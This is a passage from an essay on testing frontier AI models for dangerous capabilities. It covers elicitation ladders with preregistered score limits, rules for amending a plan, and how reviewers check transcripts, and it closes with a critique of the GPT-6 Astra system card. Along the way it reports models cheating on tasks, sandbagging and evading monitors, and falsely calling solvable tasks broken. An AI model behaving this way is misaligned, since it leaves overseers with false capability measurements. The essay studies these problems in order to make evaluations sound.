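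Counting a run as a success when the model stole the answer overstates its ability, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. Counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding these runs removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

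The best treatment is to repair the task and run it again, as METR recommends for other bugs. When that isn't possible, the plan can require an all-clear to hold with every cheating run counted as a success, and a crossing to hold with every one counted as a failure. Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 8 more. With a threshold of 20%, 10 successes would support an all-clear but 18 wouldn't, so the result is undecided until the testers repair those 8 tasks.

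METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. The rule on cheating should therefore apply to every rung, and testers should compare the cheating rate across rungs. If a new prompt doubles the score and triples the number of cheating runs, much of the apparent gain may come from cheating.

METR advises against thresholds that depend on whether a model succeeds at least once, because such results vary a lot and give testers more room to rerun a test until they like the answer. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so two teams that each made ten attempts would get different results almost half the time. An average over many tasks varies much less. If an attacker would need only one success, testers can still use each task's success rate to estimate the chance of at least one.

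The choice of formula for the interval can change the conclusion when a result is close. For 12 successes in 100 tasks, the Wilson method, a common approximation, gives a 95% interval with an upper end of 19.8%, which is below the 20% threshold. The exact binomial method puts the upper end just over 20%. Either formula is defensible, so the plan should name one before anyone knows the score.

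## A complete ladder with numbers, and how to register and amend it

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 20% of a set of attacks on simulated company networks without human help. The developer is worried about a criminal group with a paid account. The group can use the developer's public fine-tuning service and can afford 100 million tokens per attempt, but it doesn't have the model's weights. The testers have 40 development tasks and 100 held-out tasks, and on each rung they attempt every held-out task five times. All the figures are illustrative.

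| Rung | Methods | Staff days | Cost | Enter if | Leave when | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain prompt | One prompt, written reasoning, no tools | 2 | $2,000 | Always | Score is 28% or more: stop. Otherwise move up | Crossed, or a baseline score only |
| 2. Standard scaffold | Command line and usual hacking tools, 2 million tokens | 8 | $8,800 | No crossing on rung 1 | As rung 1 | Crossed, or a score for this set-up only |
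| 3. Improved scaffold | Repairs after failure analysis, two scaffolds of different design, 10 million tokens | 25 | $31,000 | No crossing on rung 2 | Score is 28% or more, or projected score is 8% or less with no refusals: stop. Otherwise move up | Crossed, or below the threshold for this attacker for six months |
| 4. Changed model | Refusal-free version, then training on demonstrations, 10 million tokens | 20 | $74,000 | Rung 3 gave no decision, or another trigger for fine-tuning applies | Score is 28% or more, or projected score is 11% or less: stop. Otherwise move up | As rung 3 |
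| 5. Large budget | Best set-up so far, 50 million tokens | 10 | $17,000 | Rung 4 gave no decision | Always stop | As rung 3, or undecided |

The 28% limit is the upper boundary for 100 tasks. The lower boundary of 13% leaves no room for untried methods, so the ladder uses stricter limits for an all-clear. It allows 2 points for methods that somebody may invent in the next six months. Until the testers have fine-tuned the model, it allows another 4 points for the gain from fine-tuning, because training on successful hacking runs added no more than 4 points in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. On rung 3 the testers must therefore show that the success rate is below 14%, which requires a score of 8% or less. After fine-tuning they need to show only that it is below 18%, which requires a score of 11% or less. These limits are calculated for one attempt per task, so they are slightly cautious when the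 score is an average over five attempts.

To allow for extra compute, the testers project the model's capability curve from the last doubling of the budget to the attacker's 100 million tokens and compare the projected score with the limit.

A score of 5% or less is too low to project from, so the testers also run the 40 development tasks once at 100 million tokens and clear the model only if it solves at most one. At $20 per attempt, this costs $800.

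The first two rungs can't produce an all-clear because, as in AISI's illustration, extra compute alone can add more than the threshold. An all-clear therefore takes at least 35 staff days and about $42,000. Climbing all five rungs takes 65 staff days and about $133,000.

The costs are based on assumed prices of $1,000 per staff day, $50,000 for training on rung 4, and $1, $4 or $10 per attempt at the three token budgets. The $10 is AISI's average at 50 million tokens. The top rung has 700 attempts, including development runs. If each cost $60, slightly more than AISI's most expensive run, the rung would cost $52,000 instead of $17,000.

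### Three models on the ladder

The table shows how three invented models would do. Projected scores are in brackets.

| Rung | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 31% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | Not run | 5.2% (5.9%) | 5.8% (9.8%) |
| 4 | Not run | Not run | 7.0% (12.3%) |
| 5 | Not run | Not run | 10.6% (12.6%) |
| Result | Crossed | All-clear | Undecided |

Model A succeeds in 155 of 500 attempts on rung 2. The testers read the successful transcripts and find that it cheated in 12 of them. Counting those as failures leaves 143 successes, or 28.6%, so the model still crosses the threshold. Testing ends after 10 staff days and about $11,000, and the developer adds the safeguards. Higher rungs could only have shown that the model is even more capable, so they would be worth running only if the developer had a second, higher threshold.

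Model B succeeded in 26 of 500 attempts on rung 3, and 25 of those successes came within the first 5 million tokens. Its curve is almost flat, so the projected score is only 5.9%. It refused nothing, and no other trigger for fine-tuning applies. The testers can clear it without running rungs 4 and 5, because the margin covers what those rungs might add. This result depends on very few late successes, and three more would have made rung 4 necessary. It also depends on the 4 points allowed for fine-tuning, which come from a single older model. A developer with results from its own earlier models should use those instead.

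On rung 3, Model C scores about the same as Model B, but it is still improving as the budget grows, so it moves up. On the top rung it succeeds in 43 attempts by 25 million tokens and 53 by 50 million. Its score of 10.6% is below the 11% limit, but the attacker has the budget for one more doubling, and another 2-point gain would bring the score to 12.6%. The testers have no rungs left, and they can neither give an all-clear nor say that the model has crossed the threshold.

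AISI treats the score from a curve that is still rising as a lower bound on the model's capability, and reports that the latest models scored higher on its hacking tasks with 100 million tokens or more. The testers may claim only that Model C succeeds in about 11% of attempts at 50 million tokens and that they haven't shown it to be below the threshold. The developer can treat it as over the threshold or pay for a sixth rung at 100 million tokens. At $20 per attempt, the 500 scored attempts would cost $10,000. The measured score would replace the projection and would have to be 11% or less.

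The report on Model C should also give the cost per success. Its 500 attempts cost about $5,000 and 53 succeeded, so each success cost about $94. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that if a model can carry out an attack alone, even rarely, the cost of trying again is sometimes the only remaining barrier. On that view, 20% may be too high a threshold for attacks that a criminal can repeat unnoticed. The developer should decide whether to lower the threshold before its next test, but should not change it for Model C, because it already knows Model C's score.

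### What the registered plan must fix

The next table lists the parts of the plan besides the ladder that the developer must settle before the first run, with entries for the example.

| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier, provider and settings, and a rule for later versions |
| Task sets | The 40 development and 100 held-out tasks, with a dated copy of each |
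| Scoring | Average of five attempts; treatment of cheating, broken tasks and partial success |
| Rungs | Methods, required tools and number of different set-ups on each |
| Rules | The 28%, 11% and 8% limits, the projection formula and the triggers for fine-tuning |
| Budgets | Minimum staff days and tokens on each rung, and a maximum for the whole test |
| Who decides | A named person who is not responsible for the release date |
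| If time runs out | Undecided, and the developer treats the model as over the threshold |

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so the plan needs a rule for which version the result covers. The rule might let the result stand if later training only corrected the model's tone, and require the testers to repeat the highest rung after any other change. An outsider should be able to apply the rule without asking the developer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to record the exact version of the test code, since a small change to it can alter a score.

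The minimum budget prevents testers from reporting a low score after two days on a rung that should take 25. They may leave the rung early only if they have dealt with every major type of failure in METR's categories. The maximum lets the developer plan a release date.

One person runs the held-out tasks and tells the elicitation team only whether to move up. Someone else applies the rules and signs the result. If a limit is ambiguous, that person should choose the reading that requires more testing.

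The rule for running out of time matters most when the test is going badly. Suppose the release date arrives while Model C is on rung 4, with a latest score of 7%. Under the plan, the testers can give an all-clear only if the last rung they completed allowed one. Rung 3 did not, so they can't give one, even though a developer in a hurry might report the 7% as reassuring. If the developer can't fine-tune the model at all, rung 4 counts as not done and the limit stays at 8%.

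Escalation rules without numbers leave too much to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's promise to carry out in-depth evaluations if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The quoted passage gives no score that would rule proficiency out, and it places prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools in the second stage. A weak first test could therefore appear to rule out a capability before anyone has tried to elicit it.

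### Registering before anyone can try the model

Preregistration protects a study because researchers commit to a plan before the data exist. In model testing, however, anyone with access to the model can produce the data in an afternoon, try several plans and register the one with the most convenient result.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this for researchers who use language models to label data. Under their proposal, researchers develop a procedure on current models, register it, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews written in 2020 were AI-generated, which should be none. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which should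 be true about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models and noted which ones gave a false result. They registered the experiment in March 2026 and then repeated it on six models released afterwards.

Across all 20 models, about 73% of the combinations that gave a false result on one model no longer did so on the next. The first eligible release after the registration was xAI's Grok 4.20. Seven combinations had given a false result on the model before it, and six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20.

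An outside tester can get the same protection by registering before it receives the model, which the International Network's definition of preregistration requires. Registering before having access is harder for a developer, whose staff may use unfinished versions for months. The developer could register when the main training run begins, before it has a version capable enough to be worth testing. It can first practise the whole ladder on its previous model, which also gives realistic figures for staff days and costs.

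A ladder needs a rule that if many attempts end in errors, the testers must repair the set-up and repeat those attempts. If they abandoned the test instead, the developer could avoid a result because of a software fault. Thomas and colleagues' template includes the opposite rule, which is to abandon a model that gives too many unusable answers and move on to the next one.

### What PREP-Eval adds

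PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, covers a whole evaluation in six phases. In the first, the team defines the purpose, success criteria, resources and risks. In the second, it chooses and justifies its methods and specifies the analysis. It writes a project plan in the third phase, which ends with preregistration. It collects the data in the fourth, analyses them in the fifth, and draws conclusions and reviews its own work in the sixth.

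In step 3.2, preregistration, the team files everything up to that point in a time-stamped repository, leaving out sensitive details. In the last step, 6.4, the team files a final report beside the original plan, listing and explaining every deviation. Carro and colleagues call these two filings the desirable minimum. A team can also keep the plan in a version-control system, which saves every draft with its date, so readers can see when each change happened.

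Teams using the protocol are expected to go back and revise. One suggestion is to make a quick first pass through the first three phases, register, get feedback from others and revise the plan before running the full evaluation. Teams run pilots in the fourth phase, after registration, and may adjust the protocol in response if they document the changes.

It may also revise its analysis after a first look at the full data, again with a written reason. This is sensible for exploratory work but risky for a ladder. If a model's projected score is 8.4% and the limit is 8%, a developer can easily find a reason to raise the limit to 9%, so a ladder's limits must be final before the first scored run.

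In the first phase, the team writes a contingency plan for each risk, including overlong evaluations and inconclusive findings. Developers are most tempted to invent a rule on the spot in these two situations.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the value of clear goals by applying the protocol retrospectively to a 2023 experiment in which researchers tried to make GPT-3 produce false statements. They found that the experiment had a target of more than 70% false statements but no measure of how varied the prompts should be. The researchers reached 74%, mostly with prompts about a few political subjects, so it was unclear how far the result applied beyond those subjects. A ladder with a precise score limit but a vague requirement for "different scaffolds" could have the same problem.

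PREP-Eval says little about elicitation. It acknowledges that there is limited theory and practice on extracting a model's capabilities, as opposed to measuring its performance. It also says that its protocol may not suit everything a large laboratory does for a frontier model, and that it poorly suits very short timelines. An outside tester with one week of access can still use the protocol by registering a standard ladder in advance and, when access begins, filling in only the model's name and the dates.

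### The objection that elicitation is a craft

The main objection to fixing a ladder in advance is that good elicitation can't be planned. A skilled tester reads the transcripts, guesses what is holding the model back and tries something nobody had thought of a week earlier. A better scaffold may also appear halfway through the test. A team that has to follow an old plan might then learn less about the model than a team with no plan.

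The results from Thomas and colleagues give this objection some support. Six of the seven combinations that produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next. This helps prevent manipulation, but it also suggests that a prompt written for last year's model may not work on this year's. The evidence is indirect, since those combinations produced false answers instead of bringing out an ability. Still, a plan that fixed its prompts in advance would probably underestimate a new model's abilities.

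A plan can fix how much work the testers do, and what makes them do more, without fixing the prompts. Rung 3 of the example requires 25 staff days, two scaffolds of different design and a repair for every spurious failure. If the projected score is above 8%, the testers move to rung 4. They decide how to word the prompts and what to put in the scaffolds, and a tester with a hunch can spend all 25 days on it.

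Staff days are a crude measure of skill, because an expert may achieve more in a day than a beginner in a week. The plan can partly correct for this with a qualifying exercise. For example, the team might have to bring the developer's previous model to within 2 points of its best known score on the development tasks before the team's work on the new model counts. This tests skill directly, but only on the kinds of weakness the older model had.

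Carro and colleagues answer the charge of rigidity more simply. They say registration shows which decisions came first, and a team may depart from its plan if it explains why. That is enough for an ordinary benchmark, where readers can discount a result they don't trust. But in a test for a dangerous capability, explaining a departure doesn't remove the risk. A developer could skip rung 4, explain honestly that its training system had broken down, and release a model that nobody had fine-tuned.

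### Amendments that only add effort

A stricter rule lets amendments raise the effort but never lower it. After registration, testers may add methods, staff time, tokens or whole rungs, but everything in the original plan stays in force. They may not raise the limits for an all-clear, shorten a rung, drop a held-out task or reduce the allowance for untried methods by more than the ladder already provides. If they can't complete the original plan, they record what they didn't do and make a weaker claim.

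Suppose someone publishes a better hacking scaffold while the testers are on rung 4. The testers try it on the development tasks, where it raises the score by 6 points, so they file an amendment adding it to rungs 4 and 5. It can't replace the two scaffolds they already have, because it might do worse on the held-out tasks, so they run all three and count the highest score. Adding a scaffold this way, like adding an unplanned rung, can't make a false all-clear more likely.

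Adding held-out tasks to a rung that the testers have already scored gives them a second look at the result rather than adding effort. A model that scored 9% on the first 100 tasks might score 8% on all 200 by luck. The testers may add tasks only to a rung they haven't scored yet, unless the plan already includes a correction for the second look.

The rule also has to cover broken tasks. If three held-out tasks turn out to be impossible because of a bug, the testers fix them and rerun them on every rung. If they can't fix them, they count all three as successes when deciding whether to give an all-clear. This adds 3 points to the score, so the developer has a strong reason to fix the bug.

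The International Network asks evaluators who refine their methods to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected results. Each amendment should also state which scores the team had seen when it made the change, because a team that added a scaffold without knowing any held-out results could not have aimed for a particular outcome.

### Preventing endless testing

If the plan can only grow, testing may never finish. Suppose the team plans 20 working days, a promising new technique appears every 10 days, and each one takes 4 days to try. The total length *L* is then

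*L* = 20 + 4 × (*L* ÷ 10)

which gives about 33 days. If each technique takes 10 days to try, the equation has no solution, because new work arrives as fast as the team can finish the old.

The plan therefore needs a deadline for adding methods and a cap on the extra work. In the example, the testers might accept new methods until the fifteenth working day and spend at most 13 extra staff days on them, a fifth of the original total. Anyone may suggest a method, but only the named decision-maker can add it. These rules stop a critic, or a rival within the company, from delaying a release with a stream of suggestions.

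A technique that arrives too late for this test goes into the next one. Until then, the 2-point allowance for future methods has to cover any gain from it. The testers can spend a day checking whether it does by trying the technique on the development tasks. If the technique adds 1 point, the all-clear stands, but if it adds 6, the allowance was too small and the result becomes undecided.

Endless testing can also suit the developer, which might keep using the model without safeguards while truthfully saying that its evaluation is still under way. To prevent this, the developer should treat the model as over the threshold from the registered end date until the testers reach a decision. This gives the developer a reason to finish testing, because the safeguards must stay in place until then.

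The drawback of the one-way rule is that every added set-up makes a false alarm more likely, though the cap limits this. The alternative is to let testers reduce the effort when they think that is justified, and they will be most inclined to think so when the release date is close.

### How much of the plan to make public

A public plan lets anyone object to a weak rung before the test and notice if the rules change later. But publishing some of its contents could cause harm or spoil the test.

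A developer could train its model on published tasks, or the tasks could end up in a later model's training data by accident. The International Network recommends keeping benchmark questions or answers private for this reason. It also warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. A model trained on a detailed description of the ladder might recognise the test more easily.

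*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could also be sensitive to share. For example, if a new scaffold raises a model's success rate at hacking from 6% to 30%, it would be useful to criminals too.

Publishing the threshold is less of a problem, because knowing that the developer will add safeguards at 20% doesn't help anyone break into a network. If an outside evaluator set the threshold and published it, the developer could aim for a score just below it. But a developer that sets its own threshold already knows the number, so secrecy only keeps the public from checking it.

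| Option | Who can object before the test | What could leak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registration | Anyone | Everything in the text | Developers will leave out whatever is sensitive |
| Sealed, timestamped plan | Nobody outside the company | Nothing until the developer opens it | A developer can seal several plans and open the most convenient |
| Plan lodged with a regulator or outside evaluator | The recipient | Whatever the recipient fails to protect | The public must trust the recipient to read it critically |

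To seal a plan, the developer can publish its *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so when the developer later publishes the plan, anyone can confirm that it is the original. The hash proves that the plan was written before the hash was published, but not that the plan is good. The developer should also number its sealed plans, state publicly which model each one covers, and commit to publishing all of them by a fixed date. Otherwise it could seal one plan with a limit of 8% and another with a limit of 15%, and reveal only the second.

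A regulator or outside evaluator can read the sensitive parts and ask for changes before the test starts. Their review helps only if their staff know enough about elicitation to recognise a weak rung. An evaluator that depends on the developer for future work may also be reluctant to object.

PREP-Eval allows both private and public registration, and suggests sharing a plan with secure third parties or review boards when the plan's content calls for it. It treats the handling of information hazards as out of scope. For a ladder, it is probably best to divide the plan. The developer publishes the threshold, the limits, the rungs in general terms, the budgets, the amendment rule and the name of the decision-maker. It deposits the tasks, the training data and the detailed methods with an outside evaluator, and publishes a hash of that part so that neither of them can change it unnoticed.

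The results can be divided the same way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires at least a list of the elicitation methods used in each evaluation, and asks for enough detail for third parties to judge whether the elicitation was adequate. That much detail may be unsafe to publish for the most dangerous methods. In that case, the public report can give the kind of method and the number of staff days and tokens used, while the outside evaluator reads the full account and publishes its own opinion on whether the effort was enough.

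## Checking whether the ladder was followed

A reviewer can do part of this check with only the plan and the report. The plan sets the staff days, token budget, attempts and limits for each rung, and the report should give the actual figures. Where the two differ, the reviewer should find a dated amendment that added effort. But a faulty set-up can produce a low score even when every figure matches the plan, and the reviewer needs the transcripts to rule that out.

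### Which failures may stand

METR asks testers to read every scored run that fell short of the best possible score and to write down why. A third party then checks that each failed run has such a summary and that the procedure allows the failure to stand. It must be a real failure or a tradeoff, because testers have to fix the spurious ones. At least one of these must also be true:

- The failure did not appear on the development tasks.
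- It is a real failure that the testers tried to fix there, without success.
- It is a tradeoff that they fixed there, but the fix didn't carry over to the held-out tasks.
- It remained after they had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure.

For example, a run in which the model forgot its goal can still be valid if the testers tried a note-keeping scaffold on the development tasks and it didn't help, but not if they saw the problem on those tasks and fixed only two other causes of failure.

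Read literally, METR's wording makes a failure acceptable if it meets either condition. A bug that cut off the instructions could then be accepted as long as it first appeared in the scored run, even though the rest of the procedure forbids this. A reviewer should require both conditions.

Checking every run may take too long, but a reviewer can check a random sample. In the worked ladder, Model B failed 474 of its 500 attempts on rung 3, and its projected score was 5.9%, against a limit of 8%. Eleven more successes would have blocked the all-clear, so the reviewer needs to know whether at least 11 of the failures were spurious. If they were, a random sample of 112 failed runs would include at least one spurious failure 95% of the time. Finding none in a sample of that size is therefore good evidence for the result, provided the reviewer, not the developer, picks the runs.

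### Warning signs

METR also lists patterns that should make a reviewer suspicious. The last column adds other explanations to check before accusing anyone.

| Pattern | What it may mean | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent failure on easy tasks | Poor elicitation | Wrong difficulty labels |
| Occasional success on very hard tasks | Lucky guesses | Wrong difficulty labels, or real ability |
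| Six runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 | Ambiguous task, crashes, poor elicitation or lucky guesses | One hard step that unlocks the rest |
| Total score falls after testers exclude or repeat runs | Gaming | Cheating or a proven bug in the excluded runs |
| Development score far above held-out score | Overfitting | Chance, or easier development tasks |

As tasks get harder, a model's success rate should fall from near 100% to near zero. The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* do not follow this pattern. On a set of attacks against real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy tasks, 15% of the Medium, 17% of the Hard and 0% of the Elite. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30%, 39% and 0%. Irregular grouped the tasks by predicted difficulty, and those predictions may have been poor. The set-up may also have held Sol back on the easy tasks, in which case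 the jump from Sol to Astra overstates the difference in ability. Transcripts of Sol's failures on the easy tasks would help a reviewer decide between these explanations.

Excluded runs deserve particular attention because discarding a few can change the result. Suppose 18 of 60 runs succeed, a score of 0.30, and the testers discard six runs as faulty. If five of those six were successes, the score drops to 13 out of 54, or 0.24, and the model passes if the all-clear limit is 0.25.

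METR lets testers alter and rerun a suspiciously easy task only if a clear bug made it differ from its specification, or if new human attempts show that it has become much easier. Testers can exclude a task because the model memorised the solution only if they have specific evidence beyond a surprisingly high score, such as a long verbatim quotation from a published answer.

A gap between development and held-out scores can easily be noise. With 40 development tasks and 100 held-out tasks, each run once, a 10-point difference is only a little more than one standard error. The gap is more worrying if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets.

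### Two declarations and how to test them later

At the end, METR wants the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient. The first declaration means only that no approach they know of would predictably bring a large gain within a week. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that does. A reviewer can check the first declaration against the testers' working notes. If somebody wrote "summarising the context would probably double this, no time", the declaration is false.

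The second declaration is a forecast, and the reviewer can check it only if the testers gave a number and a date. The worked ladder allowed 2 points for methods invented in the next six months. If Model B, which scored 5.2%, reaches 9% with the best scaffold available six months later, the allowance was about 2 points too small, and the developer should increase it for the next model.

METR suggests testing both declarations afterwards, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing later performance with the projection. Glazunov and Brand beat Meta's score without any arrangement with Meta, raising GPT-4 Turbo's result on the buffer-overflow exercises from 0.05 to 1.00.

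Coding benchmarks provide more examples, since many teams build scaffolds for the same models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of a set of coding tasks with the SWE-agent scaffold and 38.8% with Agentless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% with SWE-agent and 53.6% with PatchPilot. A team that stopped at 33.6% could have declared in good faith that it knew of no easy improvement, even though another scaffold scored 20 points higher.

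*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. At the harder level, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold alone moved its accuracy by up to 28 points. These results went against the prediction Starace had registered before the comparison, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

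A second team that fails to beat a score provides weaker evidence than one that succeeds, especially if it works outside the company. Developers' coding scores are consistently a few points above the best that open-source scaffolds achieve with the same models (80.9% against 77.6% for Claude Opus 4.5). The second team should therefore report its hours and tokens, so that readers can judge how seriously it tried. It should also be free to publish any higher score it gets.

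### Analysing transcripts at scale

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and several other organisations, describes a method for analysing more transcripts than anyone could read. The analyst states a purpose, organises the logs in a database, reads some by hand, narrows the question, builds a *scanner*, checks it against human judgements and then uses the results. A scanner is any automated way of finding a pattern in logs, such as a search for a fixed phrase or a language model with written grading instructions.

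In the researchers' example, agents attempted 40 hacking tasks ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and scored unexpectedly low. In some of the low-scoring runs, the agent called a necessary step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those that were worded differently. The researchers then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal.

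The scanner chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. While reviewing these results, the team noticed that some models abandoned a task by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. The team then widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this, so the 99.0% applies to the earlier, narrower definition.

How much a scan can establish depends on the problem:

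| Problem | What the logs can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated runs | Which runs hit a token, turn or time limit | Whether more budget would have brought success |
| Broken tools | Explicit errors such as "command not found", and timeouts | Whether the agent caused the error, and whether it mattered |
| Refusals | Open refusals and, with a good scanner, many indirect ones | Deliberate underperformance that looks like honest failure |

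Tool errors are easy to count, but the count alone doesn't show whether they caused runs to fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise analysts to compare how often a problem occurs in failed and successful runs before blaming it for the failures. Suppose tool errors appear in 30 of 40 failed runs and 15 of 20 successful ones. The rate is 75% in both groups, so the errors probably didn't decide the outcome. Even if they were more common in failed runs, hard tasks might cause both the errors and the failures. Testers can check whether the errors caused the failures by repairing the tool and repeating the runs.

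Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the hardest problem to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in such a model's transcripts has learned little about whether it sandbagged, and should look for the results of supervised training instead.

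Scanners also miss things, so the reviewer should read some of the transcripts that a scanner passed as clean. Dubois and colleagues recommend this to measure false negatives, and advise validating the scanner again whenever the model behind it changes. They also suggest that a scanner that detects refusals could trigger further elicitation. Such a scanner could apply a plan's escalation rule during the test, without waiting for a reviewer.

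Transcripts can also reveal faults in the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test of customer-service agents, looking for tasks that almost every model failed and on which stronger models did relatively worse. Language models picked out suspicious cases and people checked them. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed: nine contradicted the policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. This score counts a task only if the model succeeds in all five attempts.

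Most of that rise comes from dividing by a smaller number of tasks. On average, the models reliably solved about 10 of the original 50 tasks and about 10 of the 25 that remained after the flawed ones were removed, so they had hardly ever solved the flawed ones. Nobody knows how many of those they would solve if the tasks were repaired. When deciding whether to give an all-clear, the worked ladder would count all 25 flawed tasks as successes, for a score of about 35 out of 50, or 70%.

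### Reading the GPT-6 Astra report

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, confirmed the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity. It rated the model High but below Critical in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. The table uses the text of the capability assessment to compare these conclusions with what a ladder would require.

| Conclusion | Elicitation described | Budget stated | Reason for stopping |
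|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: Critical | OpenAI's Codex scaffold at its highest effort, web access, up to 64 subagents | 29 and then 12 hours on a browser; up to 12 hours on an operating system | Threshold reached |
| Biology and chemistry: not Critical | Python and specialist tools on some tests; a version without refusals | No tokens or staff time | None given |
| AI self-improvement: not High | Coding agents, with GPUs on some tests | One GPU for five hours on one test; no tokens or staff time | None given |

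The cybersecurity conclusion needs the least scrutiny, since more elicitation could not reverse it. The reviewer only needs to check that the successes were genuine, and OpenAI provides some information that helps. Astra's first browser exploit worked on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, so the testers had it attack the official release, where it succeeded after 12 more hours. OpenAI also warns that a perfect score on one public benchmark may be partly due to known vulnerabilities the model remembered.

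In biology, OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper estimate, which is one of the methods METR permits for handling them. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, counting 16 refusals this way raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, above the 80% threshold.

The tests for the Critical level are harder to judge. Astra came closest to the threshold when predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, scoring 0.528 against 0.600. OpenAI deserves credit for saying that all its results are lower bounds and that fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds might bring out more. But it gives no safety margin, so a reader can't tell whether another month of elicitation would add 0.01 or 0.10. OpenAI also describes these thresholds as preliminary.

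An odd score on a test that OpenAI is retiring would also be worth asking about. Astra scored 0.0% at picking out which of five proteins would bind to a target, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Exactly one protein in each group was correct, so anyone who knew that and guessed would be right about 20% of the time. The model wasn't told how many were correct, but transcripts showed that some unfinished versions had inferred it from the name of a setting in the test environment. Scores may have depended more on knowing that number than on knowing biology.

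For AI self-improvement, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05% on fixing 41 real bugs from the company's own research. It says this is below its threshold for High, but the text doesn't state the threshold. The score corresponds to 32 bugs out of 41, and the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 88%. If the threshold were 85%, it would fall inside that interval, and the result wouldn't settle whether Astra was below it. Another test in this group gave the agent five hours to improve a small model, half the original limit. The shorter limit saves money, but it may also lower the score, and a low score on this test is reassuring.

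Details of the set-up that seem minor can greatly change Astra's score. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments with a scaffold that let it carry its own notes forward. It scored 99.9% on the same environments with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The second set-up also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

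Several small shortfalls can add up to a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives the example of nine settings that each retain 95% of a model's performance, which together leave 63% if the effects are independent. In the paper's audit of academic papers, only 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on.

A public report can't contain everything a reviewer wants. OpenAI rightly withholds details of security flaws that may still be unfixed. Its internal files may contain a registered plan, staff records and reasons for stopping. OpenAI's charts plot some cybersecurity scores against the tokens used, and it says more about elicitation than most companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison did.

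But budgets and numbers of attempts are much less sensitive than exploits, and some evaluators publish them. For The Last Ones, AISI reports ten runs of up to 100 million tokens for each of three models. Three other models had fifteen runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five that went further, and AISI marks on its chart where the number of runs drops. Irregular gives no such figures in its account of Astra, so a reader can't tell how hard Irregular tried on the tasks Astra failed.

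Even an outside evaluator may have to rely on the developer's account of its elicitation. METR did so in part when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, and disclosed this. For Astra's two "not reached" conclusions, OpenAI could let an outsider apply METR's review test to the transcripts. It could then publish how many runs failed, how many of those failures were accepted and how many the outsider disputed, without revealing any dangerous method.
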